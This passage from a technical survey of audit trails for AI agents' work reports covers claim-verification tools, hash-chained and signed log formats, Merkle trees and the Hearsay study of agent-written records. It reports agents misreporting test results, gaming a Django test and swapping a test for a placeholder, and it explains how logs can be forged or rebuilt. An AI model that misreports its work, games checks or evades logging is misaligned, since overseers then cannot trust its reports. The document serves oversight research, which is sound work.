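The evidence type determines what the locator must contain. A claim about the order of two events needs exactly two event identifiers. For a claim that the agent never called a certain tool, the verifier checks every recorded tool call, because an investigator's search that found nothing may have missed the call.

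Sauron also keeps rejected atoms, with the reasons. In the example, the source cited for the claim that the agent emailed the report cannot be retrieved, so Sauron rejects the claim. If Sauron deleted that atom, a reviewer could not tell whether the investigator had looked for the email without finding it or had never looked. A revised atom gets a new identifier, so the reviewer can also see whether the investigator tried several wordings before one passed.

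Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs. Using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored an F1 (precision and recall combined) of 0.96 at finding unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for the best competing program. They also built 637 pairs of runs, one with a planted fault and one without. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs.

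An audit trail should not copy Sauron's two verdicts unchanged. When its budget runs out, Sauron marks the remaining criteria "unmet" and adds a note that evidence is missing. A reader who sees only the verdict would think the records contradict the claim, when nobody has settled it.

### Sufficient fields and a list made in advance

A checker can only use what somebody recorded. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define when the recorded fields are enough to settle a particular claim. Let τ be a complete history of a run, c(τ) the true value of the claim in that history, and φ_E(τ) what the fields E preserve of it. The fields are sufficient for the claim if, for all histories τ₁ and τ₂:

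φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

A record is enough to check a claim only if the claim is true in every history that could have left that record, or false in every one. Without a version identifier, for example, the line "212 passed" doesn't establish that the tests ran on the reported code, because the harness would save the same line whether the last edit came before or after the run.

Zhu and Chang listed 12 claims about simulated hotel sales between AI buyers and sellers, such as how much a buyer gained from a deal and whether two groups of sales followed the same rules. A transcript with the final outcome settled none of them, partly because it left out the buyer's private valuation of the room. Their full receipt settled all 12, as they designed it to.

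Even perfect receipts do not reveal a run that somebody left out. So before the first sale in a new experiment, Zhu and Chang signed a manifest, a file listing every planned run, the rules for retries and the planned analysis. An outside timestamping service registered it about two seconds later, and they issued the first run's ticket only after that. The manifest listed 30 sales, from 15 buyer profiles under two conditions. All 30 produced a receipt, 24 for an accepted offer and six for a rejected one.

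Zhu and Chang then removed the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, so an integrity check found nothing wrong. The verifier compared the receipts with the manifest and returned "inconclusive coverage". In another test, they supplied all 30 receipts but withheld the buyers' private data. The verifier confirmed that no run was missing but returned "inconclusive" for the economic claims instead of accepting the reported figures.

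This is a small demonstration in one simulated market, and one operator held all the keys. An operator could also carry out a sale without registering it. For agents' work reports, the advance list could be the files to review or the names of the 212 tests. A claim about everything an agent did over a period, the kind that Zhao and colleagues analyse, needs evidence that the records cover the whole period.

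*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines coverage as C = M / N_expected, where N_expected is the number of expected events and M is the number of those with a validated record. N_expected must come from a policy or workflow rule. If an auditor took it from the log, an unrecorded event would be missing from both counts and C would stay at 1.

### Writing down what the evidence does not establish

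Brömme mainly proposes a record with six parts: the event, the property that the evidence supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it guards against. In his example, the event is a person's approval of an agent's action. The property is that someone recorded an approval, and the mechanism is a signed entry whose fingerprint a second system holds. The assumptions include a valid signing key. The limitation is that the entry does not show that the person had authority to approve or that the approval was wise. The threat is that someone later denies or alters the approval.

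For the 13:40 test run, the property would be that the test runner reported 212 passes on a named version. The limitation would be that the result does not cover code written afterwards. Brömme has not tried the model on real records, and the model does not yet include statuses such as "supported".

Brandes studies the moment when somebody starts to treat an open question as closed. He calls a claim unsettled if it can't be decided by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. Anyone with the code can check whether 212 tests pass by running them, so that claim is not unsettled. Whether the repair is ready to merge takes judgment, and the programmer settled it by merging at 14:10. Organisations usually keep the material that went into such a decision and the outcome, but often not the step between them.

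Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the resulting status, see how far to rely on it, repeat the decision or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses. The right-hand column gives answers that an honest record of the merge might contain.

| Question | Possible answer for the 14:10 merge |
|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The repair is ready, according to the agent's report |
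| Why was the claim not already settled? | No test had run since the 13:52 edit |
| On what material was it decided? | The agent's message and a look at the changed code |
| Who or what decided? | The programmer |
| Under which rule, applied how? | The full test suite must pass; she accepted the agent's word for it |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Merged, for this version of the module |
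| What does the status not establish? | That the tests pass on this version |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No test fails on the merged code |
| Can the decision be repeated? | Anyone can rerun the tests, but not her judgment |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Any developer can reopen the change with a failing test |

To answer the second or seventh question truthfully, the programmer would have had to notice that no test run covered the edit.

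But a required field does not guarantee a useful answer. Brandes took a record and blanked all 19 fields that answer the questions, and the format's basic validator still accepted it. He also examined 25 public statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

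A sufficient record can also document a wrong decision. In another of Brandes's test records, a system misapplied a rule about dates. The record was truthful and included both the rule and the dates, so a reader could reapply the rule and find the mistake.

### The 212 tests as a sequence of records

These ideas can be combined into a simple set of records for the 212-test example. Suppose the agent also posts a progress note at 13:41, just after the real test run. Version A is the code before the 13:52 edit, version B is the code after it, and version C includes a later repair. At 15:00 the claim records look like this:

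| Field | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim text | "All 212 tests pass" | "All 212 tests pass" | "One test failed on the 14:03 version. I fixed the fault and all 212 now pass" |
| Time of report | 13:41 | 14:03 | 14:40 |
| Code version | A | B | C |
| Evidence pointer | Run at 13:40 on A | Run at 13:40 on A | Run at 14:38 on C |
| Checked by | Programmer, from the stored output | Programmer, by running the tests on B | Colleague, by running the tests on C |
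| Latest status | Supported, for A only | Superseded | Supported |
| Replaces | None | None | Claim 2 |

The harness fills in the code version when the agent sends the message, because agents often leave it out. In claim 2, the version and the evidence pointer do not match, and a simple program could flag the mismatch at 14:03.

The statuses changed over the afternoon as people and the agent added entries:

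| Time | New entry | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:41 | Agent posts claim 1 | Unchecked | | |
| 13:45 | Programmer opens the stored output and sees 212 passes on A | Supported | | |
| 13:52 | Agent edits the module, creating B | Supported, for A only | | |
| 14:03 | Agent posts claim 2 | Supported, for A only | Unchecked | |
| 14:10 | Programmer merges B and cites claim 2 | Supported, for A only | Unchecked | |
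| 14:25 | Programmer runs the tests on B and one fails | Supported, for A only | Contradicted | |
| 14:40 | Agent posts claim 3 to replace claim 2 | Supported, for A only | Superseded | Unchecked |
| 15:00 | Colleague runs the tests on C and all pass | Supported, for A only | Superseded | Supported |

After the edit, claim 1 is unchecked for the current code. Claim 3 starts as unchecked even though it cites a run on the right version, because only the agent has looked at that run.

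Nobody edits an earlier entry in this scheme. Software works out each claim's status from the entries so far, as in *Assay* (Tiwari et al.), which never stores a status. This preserves the history of claim 2, which a test run contradicted at 14:25 and the agent replaced at 14:40. If the 14:40 change overwrote a single status field, the record would hold only "superseded", which could equally describe a claim that the agent had merely reworded.

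The merge entry cites claim 2, so when a test contradicts the claim, a program can immediately list the decisions that relied on it. Here the list would include the merge of version B, and the programmer would know she also has to merge the repair.

The "checked by" field should record the kind of evidence as well as the checker's name. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling payments for agents' work, labels each piece of evidence as the agent's own account, a human witness's statement or a signed machine record. In its example, an agent's account misrepresents the work, while a signed record of the changes shows a software package that nobody had approved.

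*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow close to this sequence at MewDesign, where the writers build an AI design product. Each evidence record contains a claim, an artifact, its version, the verifier, the result and a timestamp. In one episode, a review produced a new version of some code 43 minutes after the team had recorded the previous one as tested and running. The workflow cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence. About an hour later, a reviewing agent found that the automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of relying on them. This is a single episode, described by the people who designed the system.

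*AgentEval* (2026) describes a system that can withdraw a report from current use while keeping the old judgment readable. Its tests also show that fingerprints alone cannot establish which evidence is current. Checks that looked only at fingerprints accepted 36 of 48 altered cases, because the files were internally consistent even though they no longer matched the original specification, scope or other settings.

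### What did the programmer believe at 14:10?

To answer this, a reviewer hides every entry made after 14:10. That leaves claim 2, with the status "unchecked" and a pointer to a run on version A, and the merge that cites the claim. The agent had told the programmer that all 212 tests passed, and no recorded test contradicted that. The trail also contains her own check at 13:45, 25 minutes earlier, when she saw 212 tests pass. That may be why she did not look again.

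The correction to claim 2 came half an hour after the merge. A reviewer who had only the statuses from 15:00 would see that the claim was superseded and might wrongly conclude that the programmer had merged the code after the agent withdrew it.

The trail shows what information the programmer had, but what she believed has to be inferred. She may have merged without reading the message, or noticed the edit and judged it harmless. A one-line reason written at the time of the merge would be better evidence. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags a decision record created more than 24 hours after the decision. Here, even a reason written at 14:30 would be suspect, because by then she knew about the failed test.

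Entries also need two times, one for when the event happened and one for when it was recorded. Suppose a colleague had run the tests on version B at 14:05 and they failed, but the result reached the trail only at 14:30. If the entry gave only the 14:05 time, a reviewer would think the programmer could have seen the failure before she merged, and if it gave only 14:30, the reviewer would not know that someone had already found the fault before the merge.

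### What the records and checks cost

Storing the records takes little space or time. Zhu and Chang's receipts took up 9.9 kilobytes per sale and added 0.021% to the time the model needed. Checking is more expensive. Sanayei and colleagues spent $297.69 to grade 100 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $3 per run and 12 cents per criterion. The same job cost $7.80 with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.91. In a separate test, skipping the verification of atoms reduced the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03. That might be acceptable for low-stakes work, but the receipts would then cite evidence that nobody had checked.

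After an edit, someone has to recheck the claims it affects. Tiwari and colleagues measured how many claims this involves by simulating random edits to four modules at a time in five public code projects. Tying each claim to the whole project would invalidate every claim after any edit, while tying it only to its own module would miss between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. *Assay* instead fingerprints a module together with everything it depends on. With this method, 7.9% of claims needed rechecking in FastAPI, where most modules are separate examples, and 81.9% in Gin, which has only seven modules.

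*PCM* proposes a way to detect outdated test results without rerunning the tests. The agent would have to attach every later record from the same run to its claim, each adding about one kilobyte, and a later failure of the same test suite would invalidate the claim. In the 212-test example there was no later test run, so this rule would not reject the 14:03 report, but the programmer would receive the record of the 13:52 edit with it.

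### Claims too vague to check

Some claims are too vague to check. If an agent reports that "the payment module is now more robust", no locator can point to evidence for it, so the claim will stay unchecked. A reviewer can ask the agent to replace it with narrower claims, such as "the module now rejects duplicate payments".

Even specific wording leaves room for disagreement. Sauron differed from the human graders on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of those cases it had read the criterion more strictly. One criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report had "next billing May 22", which the humans accepted and Sauron did not. In 62 of the 65 cases, the disagreement was about what the criterion meant, not what the evidence showed. A record should therefore include how the checker interpreted each claim along with the claim's status.

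Zhu and Chang found a similar problem in their own carefully written rules. When they gave a language model the rules and asked it to predict the verifier's answers on 11 test items, it matched only three. They regard this result as exploratory, since they had changed the procedure after a first attempt failed, and a different model might have done better.

### When the checker is another model

Sauron's separate model call receives only a claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. But it uses the same model as the investigator, so the two may miss the same errors. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject good claims and accept bad ones, and that text an agent has planted in a file could mislead it. They have not tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

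A model can also reach the right verdict but describe the evidence wrongly. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) asked two models to interpret records of software checks. The models delivered 122 of the 128 requested answers, and every verdict was correct. But 16 responses misstated the facts and 11 others claimed more than the records allowed, leaving 95 that got both the facts and their scope right. If a trail stores a checker's explanation, the explanation needs its own pointers to evidence, because later readers may rely on its details.

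Brömme describes the problem as who assesses the assessor. A faulty checking agent can produce a signed, well-formed finding that misrepresents the evidence. He recommends that the checker use separate keys, that the audit trail record the checker's model and instructions, and that people regularly compare a sample of its findings with the underlying records. He leaves open whether keeping records about the checker solves the problem or only creates another set of records that someone must check. The 212-test claim largely avoids this problem because a colleague can run the tests without asking a model to judge anything.

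### Evidence that does not bear on the claim

Evidence for a claim can be current and genuine but prove something else. Gao gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in a buffer before sending it on, and *flushing* the buffer sends the text immediately. The task was to repair a flush command that had no effect. An agent running a Qwen model left the command unchanged and instead made the program flush after every write.

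The project's test writes some text, calls the flush command, writes again, and then checks whether any flush has happened. The agent's extra flushes were enough to pass the test. Gao then cleared the flush count after a write and called only the flush command, and no flush happened. The agent's change also caused an error with outputs that accept text but have no flush function, which had worked before.

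In this case, a trail could record the right version, a real test run and an accurate result, but that evidence would justify marking only the claim that the test passes as "supported". The claim that the flush command works needs a separate record and a test of the command itself. Pang and colleagues apply the same principle to software releases. Their workflow requires an accepted request to install a new version, as well as evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy.

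An agent can also weaken the evidence by changing the tests. Tiwari and colleagues scripted an attack in which an agent broke some code, substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault, and got approval from a careless reviewer. *Assay* blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. Swapping one test for one placeholder would have kept the total at 212 and passed that check. Tiwari and colleagues plan to record which tests ran as well as how many.

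## Proposed log formats and what their cryptography proves

The claim records in the 212-test example help a later reader only if nobody has quietly rewritten them. In 2026 several people proposed standard log formats for AI agents that use cryptography to expose such changes. These decades-old methods can show what order the entries were in, whether anyone has changed them since a certain time, and which key signed them. But the formats mostly record an agent's actions. Four of them, Agent Audit Trail, AIVS, the evidence family and Agent Flight Recorder, have no dedicated field for what the agent told its user or for whether anyone checked it.

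### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a second text with that fingerprint. All four formats use SHA-256, whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters.

A toy function can show how a chain works. To compute an entry's fingerprint, it adds up the entry's letters (a = 1 to z = 26), adds seven times the previous entry's fingerprint, and keeps the last two digits. Three one-word entries stand for the events in the example: "test" for the run at 13:40, "edit" for the change at 13:52, and "report" for the agent's message at 14:03.

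| Entry | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Calculation | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. test | 0 | 64 + 7 × 0 = 64 | 64 |
| 2. edit | 64 | 38 + 7 × 64 = 486 | 86 |
| 3. report | 86 | 92 + 7 × 86 = 694 | 94 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the edit so that the test run appears to cover the final code. They change "edit" to "read", whose letters add up to 28. The second entry's fingerprint becomes 76 (from 28 + 448 = 476), but the third entry still contains 86. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting the second entry would also leave a mismatch, because the third would then follow an entry whose fingerprint is 64.

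The toy function gives "diet" and "edit" the same fingerprint because they have the same letters, so swapping one for the other would go unnoticed. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Even a strong chain does not protect its last entry, because no later entry holds that entry's fingerprint. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the last.

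### Why the operator can rebuild the chain

Whoever changed "edit" to "read" can also replace the 86 in the third entry with 76. The third entry's fingerprint then becomes 24 (from 92 + 532 = 624), and the altered chain passes every check. The calculation requires no secret. The figures in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) come to about 0.11 milliseconds per entry, so an operator could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under two minutes.

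The rebuilt chain ends in 24 instead of 94. A customer who had written down 94 at 14:05 could now tell that something had changed. Her note is a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the log so far held by someone who does not run the log. A fingerprint that the company keeps for itself gives its customers no extra assurance. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging tool whose author, Brian Kuan, recommends that an outside witness regularly save the count of entries and the latest fingerprint.

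A checkpoint protects only earlier entries, as they stood when it was made. If the operator had changed "edit" to "read" at 14:04, the customer would have written down 24 a minute later, and her checkpoint would have protected the false version. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this limit in their 1999 work on secure audit logs. Their methods protect entries written before an attacker takes over the machine, but cannot guarantee anything written afterwards. More frequent checkpoints give an attacker less time to alter an entry before it is protected.

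Without a checkpoint, an operator can also show the chain ending in 94 to the customer and the one ending in 24 to a regulator. Each chain is consistent, and neither reader alone can detect the other version. Cryptographers call this equivocation. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks and detected none of them using the chain alone, but they detected all ten once they had published fingerprints of the original log on a public blockchain.

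### Signatures and trusted timestamps

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a record was signed with the private key and hasn't changed since. An outsider who breaks into the storage can rebuild a hash chain but can't sign it, while an operator who holds the private key can rebuild the chain and sign it.

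The reader also has to know whose key signed the log. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single archive file that contains an agent's log, the signature, the public key and a small program that checks them. The recipient needs no network connection, but no outside authority vouches for the key, so someone could replace the whole archive with one signed by a new key and include that key. _The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026) requires the checking program to report which key it used and where it found that key. Unless the reader decided beforehand which key to trust, a passing result means only that the log matches the key supplied.

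The times in a log normally come from the writer's own clock, and Msebenzi says not to treat them as evidence of when an action happened. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which receives a fingerprint of the data, adds the time and signs the two together. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed ways to stop the authority itself from backdating a document. One was to link each timestamp to earlier ones by hashes, the idea behind the chain above.

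If the harness had the third entry timestamped at 14:05, the token would show that the entry existed by then, but not that the agent sent its message at 14:03. Sharif makes these timestamps optional and estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so an operator with a busy agent would timestamp entries in batches.

Sharif also requires every entry to carry a label showing whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A refusal logged only afterwards is weak evidence that a safeguard stopped anything. But the recorder supplies the label itself, and a checking program can test only whether the rules allow that label for that kind of entry.

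### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a checkpoint at the end of a chain, a reader needs that entry and every later one. This is slow for long logs and exposes entries the reader may have no right to see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

The example now gets a fourth entry, for the programmer's merge at 14:10. The recorder hashes the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together to get A, and those of entries 3 and 4 to get B. It then hashes A and B together to get the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that the edit is in the log, the operator supplies entry 2, the fingerprint of entry 1, and B. The reader computes A, hashes it with B, and compares the result with the saved root. She learns nothing about what entries 3 and 4 contain.

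This inclusion proof needs two fingerprints in a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log of N entries needs about log₂ N fingerprints, rounded up. A million entries need 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tree-based logs of this kind in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, made the method widely known from 2013. Such logs also support consistency proofs, which let a witness who holds an old root confirm that the operator has since only added entries, without removing, changing or reordering the earlier ones.

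### The four formats compared

| | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS | Evidence family | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Tool calls and responses, decisions, delegation, escalation, errors, start and stop | Any action; a tool call by default | Shell commands, file reads and edits, tool calls | Tool calls, approvals, delegation and outside effects |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Fingerprints only | Text, outside the hash chain | Shell commands and file paths as text; fingerprints for other tools | Full content, stored separately, with optional encryption |
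| Version of the files worked on | No field | No field | Fingerprint of each edited file | No separate field; changes appear under "effects" |
| Human approval | Optional details of an override; escalations | No field | Whether a user, a rule or a program allowed the action | The approver, the prompt shown and the time |
| Signature | Optional | Optional | Required on every entry | On each batch sent to the blockchain |
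| Outside evidence of time | Optional trusted timestamp | None | None | Time of the blockchain entry |
| Outside checkpoint | Recommended | None | Left to the operator | One for each batch |
| Wording of the agent's report | No; at most a fingerprint | No dedicated field | No field | No dedicated field |
| Verification status of a claim | No field | No field | No field | No field |

A report can still enter these logs indirectly. If an agent emails its report, the recorder will log the call to the email tool. Agent Flight Recorder would keep the text of the email, while Agent Audit Trail and the evidence family would keep only its fingerprint. The 14:03 message in the example was an ordinary chat reply, so a recorder that logs only tool calls would miss it.

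To protect personal data, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. An operator could store the fingerprint of a message such as "all 212 tests pass" in the optional output field and keep the message elsewhere. A reviewer who has the message could then check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it is the original. If the operator has deleted the message, the reviewer can't recover it from the fingerprint.

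Agent Flight Recorder records the action the model proposed, what ran and what changed, but deliberately omits the model's reasoning and its interpretation of the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that reasoning traces differ between models and that contracts may forbid logging them. This record may be enough to investigate a deleted database, but an auditor of work reports also needs the agent's interpretation, to compare it with what happened.

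Some labels in these formats resemble a verification status but mean something else. Msebenzi defines three results, VALID, INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE, which all describe the log, so a log can be VALID even if the agent's report about the same work was false. Similarly, "executed" means a command ran to completion. A test command would get that label even if a test failed, and the exit code that might reveal the failure is optional.

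### Three weak points in the drafts

Stone's hash covers seven fields: the entry's number, the session, the type of action, the tool, the cost, the time and the previous entry's hash. It leaves out the inputs, outputs and errors so that operators can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But someone could also change a stored result from "1 failed" to "212 passed", and the checking program would still report the log as intact. Stone recommends storing any JavaScript that an agent runs, along with a hash of the code, as proof of exactly what ran. But the code and its hash are both among the unprotected inputs, so a forger could replace them together.

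Agent Audit Trail has a different gap, which comes from the right to erasure in EU data protection law. When an operator has to delete an entry, Sharif requires a "tombstone" in its place that records the date, the reason and the original fingerprint. The checking program uses that fingerprint to accept the break in the chain. Readers can see that an entry is missing, but they have to trust the operator about the reason. The chain also would not expose a later change to the stated reason, because the next entry holds the fingerprint of the deleted text, not of the tombstone.

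One field in the evidence family appears to link an action to the approval that allowed it. Msebenzi acknowledges that the existing software fills this field with a reference to the entry itself, and warns readers not to assume that it points to an approval. An auditor who checked only that the field was filled could easily make that mistake.

### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues are the only ones of the four to publish a detailed test of their system. On simulated agent work, the full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch, which required the recorder to prepare a blockchain transaction. Most tool calls take much longer than these delays.

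The cost of publishing checkpoints depends mainly on the network. The researchers measured the computation that the blockchain charged for and projected that covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With one event per second, an attacker would have up to 100 seconds to alter events before the next checkpoint. Batches of 1,000 would lower the cost on the cheaper network to 23 cents but give the attacker up to about 17 minutes. These prices are based on particular fees and exchange rates, which fluctuate.

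The blockchain stores only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root. If the operator loses the log, the root shows only that a log existed, so the two sides in a dispute still have to agree on who keeps the data. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can be given only those three keys.

The separate fields also made searching easier. In a simulated attack, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, so investigators of a real incident may see a smaller difference.

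### What OpenTelemetry keeps by default

Many companies will rely on the monitoring tools they already have instead of adopting a special audit format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describe what a program should record about each call to a language model.

The required fields are the type of operation and the provider. The conventions also recommend recording the model's name, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes and generates), and the reason the model stopped generating. Messages, system instructions and the list of available tools are "Opt-In", so a program records them only if someone enables it. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive data.

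For the 14:03 report, the default record might show the model's name, that it wrote 180 tokens and that it stopped normally, but it would not include the sentence "all 212 tests pass". An organisation that wants to audit its agents' reports has to switch on message recording before the work begins.

These defaults could still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, writes that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Wang also lists evaluation results among the things the conventions name. These results are the closest thing in any of these formats to a verification status, but a score for a whole reply would not show which of its claims someone had checked.

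### Who stands behind these documents

Agent Audit Trail, AIVS and the evidence family are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and people may cite it only as work in progress. The IETF's status page for the first version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual submission, with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The draft's cover is marked "Standards Track", which is the status its author hopes it will get.

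The three authors work at CyberSecAI, SwarmSync.AI and Headless Oracle. Stone and Msebenzi base their drafts on software that they or their companies publish, and Kuan plans to fund halo-record by selling a hosted witness service. All three would gain if customers decided they needed such logs. The designs may still be sound, but an operator should not present any of these formats to a customer as an established standard. Agent Flight Recorder is a research prototype of about 1,500 lines of code, from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

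*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a related IETF project that is further along in standardization. The IETF published the design as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, with the consensus of its community. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software passed a security test. A separate transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log that can only grow, and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so the issuer cannot later deny the statement or replace it unnoticed.

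SCITT was designed for software supply chains, but the log accepts statements about anything. An agent's claim and a colleague's later check could each be a signed statement about the same version of the code. SCITT would preserve both but would not show whether either was true. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but "holds them accountable".

The IETF (2026) slides for the SCITT working group's July meeting list two more standards published that summer, one for receipts and one for signing a document's fingerprint instead of the full document. Another standard, for how programs send statements to the log, was awaiting publication.

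The slides show that agent logs are far from a common format. Seven teams had tried to make their records work together, and each had written its own rules for turning a record into bytes before hashing it. Differences in such rules can

 give two programs different hashes for the same identifier, for example if one hashes the raw bytes and the other hashes their written form. Steven Mih, who reported the results, proposed a shared set of rules developed from his own draft. Another proposal, under discussion on an IETF mailing list, would make the agent's operator the issuer and put an independent custodian in charge of the log, with checks for gaps in the sequence numbers.

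Brooks (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, reproduces a draft charter by Mirja Kuehlewind and Henk Birkholz for a working group on auditing agents. The group would define common data formats for agents' tool calls and delegation, and for prompts, conversations and approvals. Conversations would include agents' reports, although the stated purpose is to capture what the user wanted and decided. In slides from late July, Mih still refers to the group as yet to be set up.

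### Order, truth and completeness

Suppose a recorder has signed every entry in the 212-test log and a customer holds a checkpoint from 14:05. If the log passes every check, the customer knows that the entries were in this order by 14:05, that nobody has changed them since, and that the holder of a particular key signed them. The entries appear in the order the recorder wrote them. When an agent runs several tools at once, the recorder still has to write their entries one after another, so Bindschaedler and colleagues mark such entries to stop readers from inferring that one action led to the next.

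The customer does not know whether the entries were true when the recorder wrote them. Stone acknowledges that an agent in control of its own logging could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, and recommends a separate, isolated logging process. Sharif allows an agent to write its own log only at the two lowest of five trust levels, and recommends an independent recorder above that. In the Hearsay experiment, described in the next section, a sealed log was false.

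The customer also does not know whether the log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. Msebenzi requires software to raise an alarm when it fails to record an action, because the log will later look as if the action never happened. Sharif requires an entry documenting any gap left by a crash. Both rules depend on the software detecting its own failure.

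Entries can also disappear from the end of a log. Msebenzi's format allows a final signed entry with the total count, but it is optional, so someone who removes it along with the last few entries leaves a shorter log that passes every check. Sharif's format treats a log without its closing entry as the result of a crash, so the reader at least knows that the end is missing. An outside witness who had saved the count would know how many entries to expect.

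A reader needs a source outside the log, such as a build server's list of test runs, to find an action that was never logged. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest instead sending all tool calls through a gateway on special hardware that can prove to outsiders that it is running a published, unmodified program. An operator could then no longer switch off the recording unnoticed. The proof would cover only calls that went through the gateway, and an attacker who stole the hardware's key could forge the proof.

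## The Hearsay experiment on records written by the agent's own software

To check a log, an outsider needs a record of the same events that the logging software did not write. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a record in sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer. The paper calls such records hearsay because a reader has only the harness's own account of what happened.

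The model Claude Sonnet 5 audited the sixteen frameworks. It read a fixed version of each framework's code three times for each property and had to cite a file and line for every finding. A framework passed if it kept a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None passed, though three had a log intended for audits that a reader could rely on only by trusting the framework that wrote it. The other thirteen had no audit log. Fourteen frameworks either kept no lasting session records or rewrote or deleted them in normal operation.

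A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeated the audit and also found that no framework passed. Two people checked 33 of the audit's other findings and agreed with 26 (79%), slightly below the 80% the researchers had set as a minimum. People checked only one of the sixteen verdicts about tamper-evident logs, the one on which the two models disagreed, and ruled that the framework, aider, had no such log. The other fifteen verdicts come only from the models' reading of the code. The audit left out Claude Code because its source is not public.

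### Missing and extra entries in ordinary records

SWE-agent, one of the sixteen frameworks, omits some of the model's tool calls from its own record. Across 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) are missing from the saved transcripts, and 19 of the runs have at least one missing call.

SWE-agent rejected 35 of the 37 missing calls and told the model why, but saved neither the calls nor the rejections. It accepts one tool call at a time, and 21 of the rejected calls came from replies that contained several. The other 14 included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the remaining two missing calls.

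An unrecorded rejected call does less harm than an unrecorded edit, because SWE-agent never ran the call. But a reviewer would get the wrong answer about what the agent had tried to do, and nothing in the file would suggest that anything was missing. Across 365 unaltered records from the main experiments, the researchers found 33 that could mislead a reader in this way or by presenting the harness's text as the model's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them, and another harness, aider, wrote two.

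Records can also gain entries by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. One of its tests, TAU-bench, has agents handle requests from airline customers. To grade a run, the software resets the data and carries out the correct actions itself, using the same function the agent used. That function adds every action to a single list, and HAL stores the whole list as the agent's actions.

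The grader's actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete correct sequence. Comparing the stored lists with the agents' tool calls in the raw logs revealed the error. A reader with only the lists would have credited those 58 agents with the grader's work.

### How the benchmark works

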